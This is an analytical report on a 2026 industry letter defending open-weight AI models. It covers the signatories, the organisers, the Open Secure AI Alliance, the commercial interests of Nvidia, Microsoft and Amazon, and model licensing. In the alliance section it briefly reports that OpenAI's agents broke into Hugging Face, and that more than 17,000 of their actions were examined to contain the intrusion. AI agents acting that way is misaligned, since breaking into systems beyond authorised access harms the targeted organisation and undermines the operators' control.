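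One source of confusion is the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that Nvidia launched on Monday 27 July. It also supports open models and had more than 25 members, so its member list is easy to mistake for the letter's list of signatories. Axios named SpaceXAI, as the merged AI business calls itself, among the founding members, but joining the alliance did not put a company on the letter. Thinking Machines, also a founding member, is not among the letter's 273 names.

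Two more appeals came out within a few days of the letter. According to The Next Web, nearly 200 start-ups had made a similar plea to the White House on 23 July. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison described alongside the open-weight letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The open letter about AI that Amodei signed in July was therefore *Pacing the Frontier*, which people signed as individuals, and not the open-weight letter.

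### Who organised the letter

Much of the coverage treated the open-weight letter as Huang's own, but Huang wrote that he was sharing a letter Nvidia had "signed", which would be an odd way to describe something he had written himself. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it his letter, AsiaOne attributed its words about "premature restrictions" to him, and Lichtenberg credited him with its comparison to early open-source software. The mistake is understandable, because Huang's post drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web, and many people must have learned of the letter from it.

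The evidence of Microsoft's part in running the campaign is more direct. Microsoft hosted the growing list, decided when to stop adding names, and took enquiries through a form on its website. Willison wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter, and 虎嗅网 wrote that it had taken the lead. Neither named a source, and both may have inferred this because the letter was on Microsoft's site. Shepard, reporting within hours of the letter's appearance, described the coalition as led jointly by Nvidia and Microsoft. That is probably the safest description, with Nvidia as the more prominent promoter and Microsoft as the administrator. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show who led.

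No report appears to identify who drafted the text. If the organisers began only after the 20 July news of a possible ban, they wrote the letter and collected 25 signatures in four days. 虎嗅网 thought a sudden initiative unlikely and saw the letter as combining positions that Microsoft and others had been preparing for almost two years. Both accounts could be true, since companies that already agreed on the substance would have needed little time to settle the wording.

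It is also unclear whom the organisers invited before they published the letter. 虎嗅网 argued that a company able to bring Nvidia and Meta together could surely have contacted Google and OpenAI, and concluded that their absence was probably no coincidence. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, certainly could have reached it, but we don't know whether it asked OpenAI to sign. A company that had been asked might also still have been waiting for its lawyers and policy staff to approve the text. OpenAI's name was added within seventeen hours, which fits a late invitation or a slow approval at least as well as a refusal followed by a change of mind.

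## Who is on the final list and who else is missing

The final list for the letter that Nvidia and Microsoft promoted has 273 names. Only about 30 belong to organisations that mainly develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Google, which attracted most of the attention when they signed. Most of the other signatories build or sell things that use models.

### What the signatories do

| Main activity | Approximate number | Examples |
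|---|---|---|
| Software and other businesses | 175 | Palantir, ServiceNow, Notion, Replit, Uber |
| Cloud computing and model hosting | 30 | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI, Hugging Face |
| Model development | 30 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Cohere |
| Chips and hardware | 15 | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Cisco |
| Non-profits and community groups | 13 | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI |
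| Investment | 10 | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, ARK Invest |

Many of these organisations could go in more than one row. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all make models and sell cloud computing. Google and IBM are in the model development row, and Microsoft and Amazon are in the cloud computing row. SpaceX counts as a model developer because it now owns xAI. The hardware row includes Groq and SambaNova, which design chips and also host models on them, and Cadence and Synopsys, which sell software for designing chips. EleutherAI trains models but is a non-profit. The software row also includes organisations that fit nowhere else, such as the cable company Comcast and the mining company Mariana Minerals, and most of the smallest start-ups that were hard to place.

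Reclassifying the doubtful cases might change one of the smaller rows by five or ten names, but software and other businesses would still make up well over half the list. These companies are mostly customers for models, and the letter's arguments about cost and control are the kind customers would make. The list is therefore better evidence that businesses want open models to be available than that developers are willing to publish them.

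Around a dozen of the software companies sell computer security, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Snyk. Since their business is defending networks, their signatures give some support to the claim that defenders need open models, but don't show how much attackers would gain from the same models.

### How many independent signatories

The list includes Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as separate entries, as well as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Counting each of these pairs once lowers the total to 271, so Microsoft's "more than 270" is still accurate. Automattic and WordPress.org, both run by Matt Mullenweg, are also listed separately. Combining entries under common ownership would remove only a handful of names.

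Investment ties are more common and harder to adjust for. Y Combinator, for example, was an early investor in Dropbox, Coinbase and DoorDash, which all signed. These companies are now large enough to decide for themselves, so it would be wrong to treat their signatures as copies of Y Combinator's. A start-up might find it harder to ignore a request to sign from an investor that had just funded it.

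The signatories' size matters more here than who owns them, because the total counts Google and a newsletter as one name each. The newsletter is Interconnects AI, written by Nathan Lambert, the Allen Institute researcher who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3. His support for open models was well established before the letter. On 19 June, a week after the government's order against Fable, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that further regulation could restrict or ban open-source AI, even by accident. They published the article themselves after many media outlets turned it down.

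The list includes a newsletter, which also suggests that signing was easy once the list had opened. A large company that wanted to sign in the last week of July almost certainly could have.

### Signatories from outside the United States

At least fifteen signatories of this letter about American leadership are based abroad. They include Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, SAP and Siemens from Germany, Nokia from Finland and Sakana AI from Japan. Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, also signed. Foreign companies were involved from the start. 吕 called the first 25 signatories American but named Mistral among them.

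Most of these companies sell to American customers or use American models, so they have an ordinary commercial interest in US rules. But some of the letter's wording is odd coming from them. For instance, the signatories warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which from the US would include Germany, where Siemens is based, and Japan, where Sakana AI is based.

The letter's main request could be read as covering open models from every country or only American ones. Mistral, which signed the letter, presumably read it the first way, because a request limited to American models would do little for a company that publishes French ones.

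### The claim that only Anthropic stayed out

Anthropic's absence became the main story once OpenAI and Google had signed. Apple, Oracle and Salesforce are also missing from the list, as are two well-funded American AI start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. So is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its own models. David Sacks therefore exaggerated when he wrote on X that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" had come out for open source, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

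Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) claimed more narrowly that Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that had declined to sign. This is about right for American companies that already had a leading model on sale, but it leaves out Moonshot, whose K3 had just beaten Anthropic's best public model in one ranking. "Declined" also implies that Anthropic was asked to sign, and it is not known whether Anthropic or the other missing organisations were asked.

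None of the six American organisations seems to have publicly explained its absence, so their other actions are the only guide to their views. The most useful comparison is with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter appeared.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Alliance members plan to build open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework meant to make AI agents easier to test and audit. The case for the alliance rests largely on what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools could not tell attackers from defenders and blocked the analysis Hugging Face needed. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the break-in.

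The alliance also has a political side. In the same post, Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions on open frontier systems. That is close to the letter's main request. A company could join without agreeing with everything in Nvidia's post, but a firm opponent of open weights would be unlikely to join.

Reports of the alliance's membership ranged from "more than 25" to "more than 40". The launch-day roster in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) has 37 names. Stegmüller, in *Branchenallianz*, described these as Nvidia and 36 others, and The Next Web also gave 37. Most of the other figures are approximations of the same number. Axios named two founders and "more than 25 other companies", Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led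 Open Secure AI Alliance* gave over 30, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* gave nearly 40.

The member counts in two reports are harder to explain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* gives 35 in its headline but names 36 in the article, not counting Nvidia. Two of those, Fortinet and vLLM, were not on the launch-day roster, so the writer was probably working from a later version. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, counted more than 40 members on the morning of 28 July in Taipei, when it was still the evening of the 27th in California. Chen may have seen some very early additions or rounded up.

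By 25 October the roster had 122 names. Nvidia called all of them "inaugural partners", though at least 85 had joined after the launch. Like the date on Microsoft's page, the label makes later supporters look as if they had been there from the start.

### What the alliance reveals about the absences

Of the 37 organisations in the alliance on launch day, 29 also signed the letter (treating SpaceXAI as SpaceX). The other eight were Adobe, Capital One, Cloudera, NAVER, NetApp, Salesforce, SK Telecom and Thinking Machines. All eight had publicly joined a group that supports open models and had another week to sign the letter, so opposition to open weights is a poor explanation for their absence.

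NAVER and SK Telecom are South Korean and may have seen little reason to sign a statement about American leadership. Nvidia's post about the alliance refers to "the United States and its partners", which is easier for a foreign company to endorse. Nationality doesn't explain the absence of Salesforce, which is American and sells business software, as many of the signatories do.

Only 60 of the 122 members on the October roster signed the letter, but this roster is a worse test because many of the others joined the alliance after Microsoft had stopped adding names to the letter. Samsung and Visa, for example, were not on the launch-day roster and may have become interested only when it was too late to sign.

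OpenAI, Google and Meta, in turn, signed the letter but were not in the alliance, even in October. A missing name is therefore not reliable evidence of opposition, since by that standard Google would be both for and against open models. Meta's absence from the alliance is especially hard to read as opposition, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said when the letter came out that he was proud to support open source, according to 吕.

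### Thinking Machines and Nvidia's other partners

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is the clearest example of a company whose absence does not indicate opposition. Its first model, Inkling, has open weights. Some of the model's training data came from Kimi, so the letter's defence of distillation would have suited the company.

It also had close ties to Nvidia. In March it committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems from early 2027, a scale only the largest developers had approached, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). The same month it joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose eight founding members agreed to develop open frontier models together.

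The company may have been cautious about signing because it has not promised to keep publishing its weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that later models might be closed, and compared this to OpenAI's case-by-case approach in 2019, when Murati worked there and OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2. But signing required no such promise, and OpenAI signed while selling mostly closed models. An oversight, or a small company's lack of interest in open letters, would explain the missing name just as well.

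Cursor and the Indian developer Sarvam, two more of the eight coalition founders listed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*, are also missing from the letter. Judging by its products alone, Cursor seemed likely to sign, because it used Kimi and so had an unusually direct interest in keeping Chinese models available.

Of the six American organisations, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is the one with the least evidence either way about its position on open models. On 27 July, while the list was still open, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply enough computing power to increase the company's capacity about tenfold. SSI therefore had a reason to please Nvidia and an easy way to reach the people behind the letter, but its name never appeared on the list. The next day Sutskever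 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal about automated AI research, as Willison noted. His signature is weak evidence about his position on open weights, since OpenAI's chief scientist signed the appeal too.

### Supporters of openness who did not sign

Ai2 was arguing for open models well before the letter, and in March 2025 it advised the White House to fund a "truly open ecosystem of innovation" across several types of institution (Ai2, 2025). On 30 November 2026, it began a week of what it called fully open releases, including tools for training models and agents for scientific research. Lambert's newsletter is listed as a signatory, but Ai2 is not. Ai2 may have thought a letter about weights too modest, since it publishes much more than weights, but it has not said so.

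The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, is a similar case. It is not on the list, but in September it supported calls for the US to develop more open models, arguing, as the letter does, that they promote competition through local control and lower costs. OSI's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) presented a joint statement with the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University. OSI led the policy work on the statement, which came six weeks after the letter closed.

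There is less evidence about why Apple and Oracle didn't sign, since neither is in the alliance. Oracle rents out computing power, much as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave do, and all three of those signed. If cheaper models increase demand for computing, Oracle should benefit too. It still didn't sign, so commercial interest makes a signature more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Apple mainly sells devices, so it would lose little from either outcome compared with a company that depends on selling access to models. A reasonable guess is that Apple is indifferent.

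### The Chinese developers

The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had the most to lose from the restrictions under discussion, but none of them signed the letter, probably because signing would have meant endorsing American leadership in AI. The organisers also had good reason not to ask them, since their names would have helped anyone who wanted to portray the campaign as a defence of Chinese companies, particularly in the week when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model.

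At the time, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told an interviewer that K3's improvement came from original work on the model's architecture and not from distilling existing models, according to 吕. In the quoted remarks, Huang did not address whether Moonshot had been invited to sign the letter or would have wanted to.

No Chinese model developer is in the alliance either, although Lenovo, a Chinese hardware maker, is. Yet Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Nvidia did not mention the model's origin when it cited the episode as proof that defenders need open models.

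## Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon: sellers of chips and computing

Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign for the letter, and Amazon signed within four days. All three earn money when somebody runs a model, whoever built it. Nvidia sells the chips, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power through their cloud businesses, Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, and that more models are better for those selling the "picks and shovels" of AI. More models usually do benefit these sellers, but that depends on how much more people use models when the price falls.

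### How cheaper models can sell more computing

Cheap AI models may increase sales of computing, just as cheap printers increase sales of ink. An example with invented numbers shows what a seller of computing could gain.

Suppose a customer pays $10 to process a batch of insurance claims with a closed model. Of this, $4 pays for computing and $6 is the developer's margin, which covers its researchers, the training of its next model and any profit. Then an equally good open model appears. Several companies can host it, and competition brings the price down to $5. The computing still costs $4 because the open model does the same amount of work, so the host keeps $1.

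The price has halved. If customers respond strongly, with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, use might rise to about 2.8 times its previous level (2 to the power 1.5), taking computing revenue from $4 to about $11.30. If they respond weakly, with an elasticity of 0.2, use rises by only 15% and revenue reaches about $4.60.

| Invented example | Closed model | Open model, strong response | Open model, weak response |
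|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of use | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Units used | 1 | 2.8 | 1.15 |
| Total spending by customers | $10 | $14.1 | $5.7 |
| Spending on computing for use | $4 | $11.3 | $4.6 |

Computing revenue from use rises in both cases, but the closed developer was also spending some of its margin on chips to train new models, and it stops buying them if it loses its customers. With the weak response, the chip seller gains only about $0.60 from extra use. Its total sales therefore fall if the developer had been spending more than a tenth of its $6 margin on chips. If the developer had been spending half its margin on chips, the seller would gain only if the exponent exceeded about 0.8. With the strong response, the seller gains even if the developer had been spending the whole $6 on chips, because the $11.3 it now receives from use is more than the $10 it received before in total.

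The example leaves out the chips the open model's developer needs for training, which would add to sales. It also assumes that one seller supplies all the computing before and after the change. A closed developer decides where its model runs, but customers can take an open model to any cloud that will host it. A cloud company that had been the closed model's only host would need to keep about 35% of the larger market to earn its old $4 if customers responded strongly, and 87% if they responded weakly. A cloud company therefore has reason to want open models to be cheap and customers to run them on its own machines.

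### Nvidia

On the day of the letter, Shepard noted that open weights could spread AI around the world and drive up chip sales, which is the simplest explanation for Nvidia's interest. Forlini added a longer-term reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are big Nvidia customers, but they want to depend on it less and are looking at building their own chips. Companies that run open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main customers. A bank that runs a downloaded model is unlikely to start designing chips, and it has much less bargaining power than OpenAI. Nvidia might therefore prefer a market with many open models even if total demand hardly grew.

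Jensen Huang gave different reasons in his first post on X, which 80 Level reproduced. He wrote that AI would "be built by every country" and that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty", meaning that a country or company can run AI under its own control. He didn't mention sales, though a country that builds its own AI also has to buy its own chips. Huang's stated reasons and Nvidia's commercial interest both favor open models, so we can't tell from the post which motivated him.

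One part of Nvidia's business depends more directly on downloadable models. Nvidia and Microsoft developed RTX Spark, a line of Windows laptops and small desktops designed to run AI agents locally, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. A closed model can't run on these computers unless its developer provides the weights. The file for Kimi K3 is about twelve times the size of that memory, so owners will mostly want much smaller open models.

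Nvidia also publishes its own models, called Nemotron. It released Nemotron-4 in 2024 under its own Open Model License, which allows commercial use and lets others distribute modified versions. In December, Amazon (2026) compared its own model, Ergo, with several open-weight models, including the newer Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon ran that test and had an interest in the result, but Nemotron 3 Ultra also scored far below Ergo on the independently run AutomationBench-AA leaderboard, with 3.0 to Ergo's 70.0. The gap was much smaller on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 and Ergo 86.2.

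These releases count in Nvidia's favour, but it gives up little by making them, because it makes its money on chips and everyone who downloads Nemotron needs chips to run it.

Nvidia's arguments to the government fit the same interest. Huang had opposed limits on chip sales to China long before he met Trump about open models, and in May 2025 he called the export controls a failure. The letter does not mention chip exports, which made it easier for companies that disagreed with him about them to sign.

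Nvidia has shown no preference for open developers over closed ones since signing. On the day it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, it announced its investment in Safe Superintelligence. Forlini put the investment at $5 billion and called it a way to shore up a long-term customer.

Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, running on Nvidia's systems. If open models reduce Anthropic's profit margin, Nvidia's stake loses value. But Nvidia's annual chip sales are many times larger than the stake, so even a modest rise in sales could make up for the loss. Given its investment, Nvidia probably doesn't want Anthropic to fail, but it may well want Anthropic to have more competitors.

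### Microsoft

In his post sharing the letter, Satya Nadella (2026) called open-weight models "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem" and said the signatories wanted to strengthen American competitiveness "while protecting national security". Almost any company on the list could have made the same statements.

Nadella had been more specific the week before, in a blog post that Fortune (2026) covered on 16 July. He warned businesses using models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's that they were "paying twice", first for the tokens and then with the knowledge they handed over to make the models useful. He argued that when an employee corrects a model's mistake, the model learns how the business works, and the developer may one day use that knowledge to compete with its customer. He also complained that the labs train freely on the open internet but don't let businesses do the same with the labs' models.

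Nadella published this before the first report of a possible ban on Chinese models, so news of a ban was not the only reason Microsoft took up the cause. His warning also suits Microsoft, because a business that moves from a closed model to an open one on Azure keeps more control over the model but still rents its computers from Microsoft.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* identified several other ways in which Microsoft gains. A wider choice of models on Azure gives customers less reason to look at other platforms. Microsoft also saves money when it can avoid using expensive models in its own products. And if many developers share the market, none of them is likely to become powerful enough to threaten Microsoft's cloud or Windows. Microsoft would have this last interest even if cheaper models didn't increase demand for computing.

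Microsoft is already cutting costs by replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook with its own MAI models. According to The Decoder, the MAI models score well below the ones they replace on independent benchmarks, at about the level of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, while Copilot customers pay the same price. Microsoft claims that MAI does as well or better, but it compared MAI mostly with smaller models. It acknowledges the savings on its blog, explaining that the smaller MAI model runs on older Nvidia chips. Nvidia has less to gain from such savings because it would rather sell new chips.

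Microsoft has released little in open weights for a company that ran the campaign. It has published its Phi family of small models under the permissive MIT licence, but these were never meant to compete with the largest models. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) listed Microsoft among the companies that build closed models, some of them for particular jobs such as transcription. In December, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) gave Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection as examples of American suppliers of open-weight models. These were only examples, so Microsoft's absence proves little, but a strong Microsoft release that autumn would have been an obvious one to include.

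Microsoft also profits from closed models, especially OpenAI's. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In the invented example, Microsoft receives much of the $4 that OpenAI's customers pay for computing and, as a shareholder, has a claim on part of the $6 margin. The Anthropic deal gives it a smaller position of the same kind.

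Microsoft's stake in OpenAI makes its signature harder to explain than Nvidia's. A collapse in the price of models would help Azure and Microsoft's own products but reduce the value of that very large investment. Microsoft may have expected the gain to outweigh the loss. It may also have wanted to be covered either way, since it hosts both open and closed models, builds its own and owns part of OpenAI, and so can do reasonably well whichever kind customers choose. Its executives' lobbying in Washington suggests that it cared about the outcome.

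### Amazon

Amazon sells computing, as Microsoft does, but only Microsoft was on the first list of signatories, so selling computing is not enough to explain who signed. Forbes attributed Amazon's absence to its investment in Anthropic. *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic*, a newsletter article published before Amazon signed, pointed out that Amazon was also a major supplier of Anthropic's computing. It argued that Nvidia and Microsoft would lose out if Anthropic or OpenAI won the market for business AI.

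Amazon had a lot at stake. labindex's *Amazon* puts its investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, a figure from before 2026. But Nvidia and Microsoft also had agreements to invest in Anthropic, and they signed on the first day. Amazon may equally have received the text late.

Amazon had ordinary commercial reasons to sign. Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models, offered nearly 100 models by the end of 2025. In one batch, AWS added 18 open-weight models from developers including Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as China's Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen. Officials debated banning American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers, which would have directly affected Bedrock.

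Two weeks before the letter, Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, also talked about demand for open models in healthcare, government and humanitarian work. Vogels told Fortune (2026) that people who serve vulnerable communities won't use a system they don't trust. Open weights only partly meet this need for trust, because most developers that publish them don't disclose all of their training data.

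When Amazon signed the letter, its main models were closed. AWS describes Nova 2 Lite, from December 2025, as "proprietary". On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, called it the first open-weight model Amazon had developed itself. Of the three companies, Amazon made the clearest change after signing.

The letter probably did not cause Ergo's release. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried that Ergo came from a "production line" Amazon had begun building roughly 11 months earlier, around the start of the year. Amazon could have decided to publish the weights at any time after that. The release does show that Amazon was willing to do what the signatories wanted the government to allow.

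Ergo is also a serious model, with 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only 55 billion of them at a time, which keeps it fast and cheap for its size. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Moonshot charged for K3 in July. Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks on Amazon's internal coding test, compared with 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kimi did better than Ergo on the public tests DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game" without overtaking anyone.

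Amazon gave up less by publishing Ergo than a model developer would have. As Fried pointed out, it can give Ergo away and still make money running it. Amazon designed Ergo alongside its own Trainium chips, and a faster version, Ergo Turbo, runs on a new Amazon system at up to 2,200 tokens per second, compared with a little over 400 for the ordinary version. Customers who run the weights elsewhere may not get the same speed. Amazon's capital spending is forecast to be $220 billion in 2026, so it badly needs customers for its data centres.

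The licence helps to keep them there. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), anyone may run, modify and redistribute Ergo for free, subject to an acceptable use policy. But a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to it, the same threshold that Moonshot set for K3.

Every large cloud company is far above $20 million, so Microsoft and Google can't simply offer Ergo to their own customers and undercut Amazon. A hospital can still run it on its own machines. In the invented example, the price fell from $10 to $5 because several hosts competed, and the cloud company risked losing the computing business to them. Amazon's terms reduce that risk, but they also limit the competition between clouds that the signatories had promised open weights would bring. Ergo supports the letter's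 argument about customers' control much better than its argument about competition.

Ergo has also changed what Amazon could gain from restrictions on Chinese models. In July Amazon hosted those models and had no comparable model of its own, so a ban would mainly have lost it business. In December it was selling Ergo to fill a gap Wood had described, the lack of a capable open-weight model from a "trusted, U.S. based organization". A ban would now remove Kimi, Ergo's strongest open competitor. Amazon still hosts Chinese models, and there is no sign that it has asked for a ban, but it has less reason to fight one than when it signed the letter.

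Amazon also still offers Anthropic's models alongside Ergo, and it promotes its own chips while advertising that it hosts the largest clusters of Nvidia's. Like Microsoft, it earns money from almost anything its customers choose.

### Whether self-interest discredits the argument

All three companies had money at stake, which critics emphasized. Forlini wrote that she was "honestly not buying" what the industry's leaders were saying, though she allowed that some of their concern was probably genuine. The companies' financial interest is a fair reason to be suspicious of their talk about humanity and American leadership, but it doesn't make their claims about open weights wrong.

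The companies on the other side also had financial interests. The Next Web noted on the first day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all then missing from the list, would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Excluding every company with a financial interest from the argument would leave almost nobody with experience of building or running large models.

A company's commercial interest matters more when we have to take its word for a claim. Anyone can check that a downloaded model keeps working after its developer withdraws the original, so it makes no difference that Nvidia benefits when people believe it. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is much harder to establish. It depends on judgements about future models and attackers, and people tend to make such judgements in their own favour without noticing. Nvidia's opinion on that question therefore deserves less weight,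 as does the opinion of a company that sells closed models.

Not every company's interest is clear. Axios pointed out that open models could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins by turning AI into a commodity, but that restricting open models could also hurt closed developers by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. Chip sellers gain from cheap models only if demand grows enough to replace what the closed labs spend.

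### The objection about CUDA and Windows

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the charge more pointedly in a reply to Huang's post on X, writing that he was "looking forward to the CUDA and GPU driver open source release". Programmers use CUDA to write software for Nvidia's chips, and it is one of the main reasons customers find it hard to switch to another maker's. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that he asked the same about Microsoft's Windows and Office. Both companies wanted openness in the product that other firms sell while keeping their own core products closed.

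The most common reply was that supporting open source is separate from open-sourcing your own products. An X user named Suhail wrote that "supporting open source does not mean you must open source", and that the real problem was Anthropic's lobbying against other people's open work. The Chinese gaming site 3DM agreed, writing in *英伟达微软挺开源AI遭反呛* (2026) that Schrittwieser had confused AI models with the companies' core commercial assets. This reply works as a defence of the letter's main request, because a company can consistently want others to be free to publish weights while keeping its own products closed.

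Other developers answered with lists of what the two companies had already opened. Nvidia's open-source page includes CUTLASS, a set of templates for writing fast CUDA programs; NCCL, which handles communication between chips; and Linux kernel modules, which are part of the driver Schrittwieser had asked for. The core of CUDA is still closed. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, said Microsoft had gone from opposing open source to looking after it through GitHub, which showed that it understood the power of open technology (Healey, 2026, *Tech leaders issue letter to train Uncle Sam*). Microsoft still keeps Windows and Office closed.

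钟 thought the two sides were using "open" to describe different things, since publishing weights has different effects from publishing an operating system or an application. This is right about safety, because nobody fears that Office's source code would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic could therefore sensibly want Office opened and frontier weights kept closed.

The letter is less convincing about customers' control. The signatories promise that open weights will keep organisations from becoming "locked into a single provider". A hospital that runs an open model with software built on CUDA can replace the model in an afternoon, but replacing the chips may mean rewriting much of the software around it. The signatories' comparison with open-source software also applies at least as well to Windows, which Microsoft keeps closed, as to a model. Schrittwieser's joke doesn't weaken the case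 against a ban, but it does describe how a seller of complements would be expected to act, making the other product cheap and plentiful while keeping its own hard to replace.

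## Meta, IBM, Cohere and Mistral: developers with a record of releasing weights

Meta, IBM and Mistral were among the first 25 signatories, and Cohere joined within a day. All four had published weights well before the letter, but on different terms. IBM let anyone use its Granite models for almost any purpose. Cohere let anyone download its Command models but required a separate agreement for commercial use. Mistral had released models under both kinds of terms at different times. Meta had just begun to sell a closed model.

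### Weights and permission to use them

A business that downloads a model also needs the developer's permission to use it, which is given in a licence. Licence terms vary widely among open-weight models.

Apache 2.0, long used for software, is among the most permissive licences. Anyone may run the model, alter it, build it into a product or sell access to it without paying the developer, as long as they pass on the licence and keep the copyright notices. A non-commercial licence allows research and private experiments but not business use. Other licences fall in between. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, lets most companies use the model for free, but not large ones that sell access to it.

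The signatories' definition doesn't settle which of these they were defending. The text Nvidia published defines open-weight models as ones "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A model that businesses must pay to use could still fit that definition.

Not all of the letter's arguments apply to a model released under a non-commercial licence, though. The safety argument still holds because researchers can look for flaws in the model, but the competition argument fails because no other company can host it and undercut the developer. A business can keep the model on its own machines only if it reaches an agreement with the developer.

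Restrictive terms also do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal with the weights can ignore the licence. The terms do constrain users who follow them, such as hospitals. The public therefore bears most of the risk of the release and gets only some of the benefit. A developer could fairly answer that the restrictions protect the income that pays for its next model, and that it would not publish the weights at all without them.

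Even an Apache 2.0 licence covers only what the developer publishes. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Mistral Large 3* lists open weights and an Apache licence, but no information about the model's training data.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's case for openness in a July 2024 essay that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its closed rivals, and argued that Meta should never have to depend on a competitor's closed model. He also said Meta could afford to give Llama away because "selling access" to models wasn't its business. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so a cheap supply of AI for its apps was worth more to it than the fees it could charge for a model.

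According to *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025), lawyers suing Meta over its training data revealed that it made some money from Llama by taking a percentage of what hosting companies earned from the models.

The Llama licences also had limits that Apache 2.0 lacks. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The limit applied to user numbers at the time of the release, so a start-up that grew past it later would not need to ask. In practice the clause applied only to a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

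Europeans faced a broader restriction. According to the copy of the Llama 4 terms at ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights over the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. SAP and Siemens, which both signed the letter, could use products that others built on those models but could not build their own.

Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025. In a public letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not rule out further releases, but Meta would now decide on each one separately.

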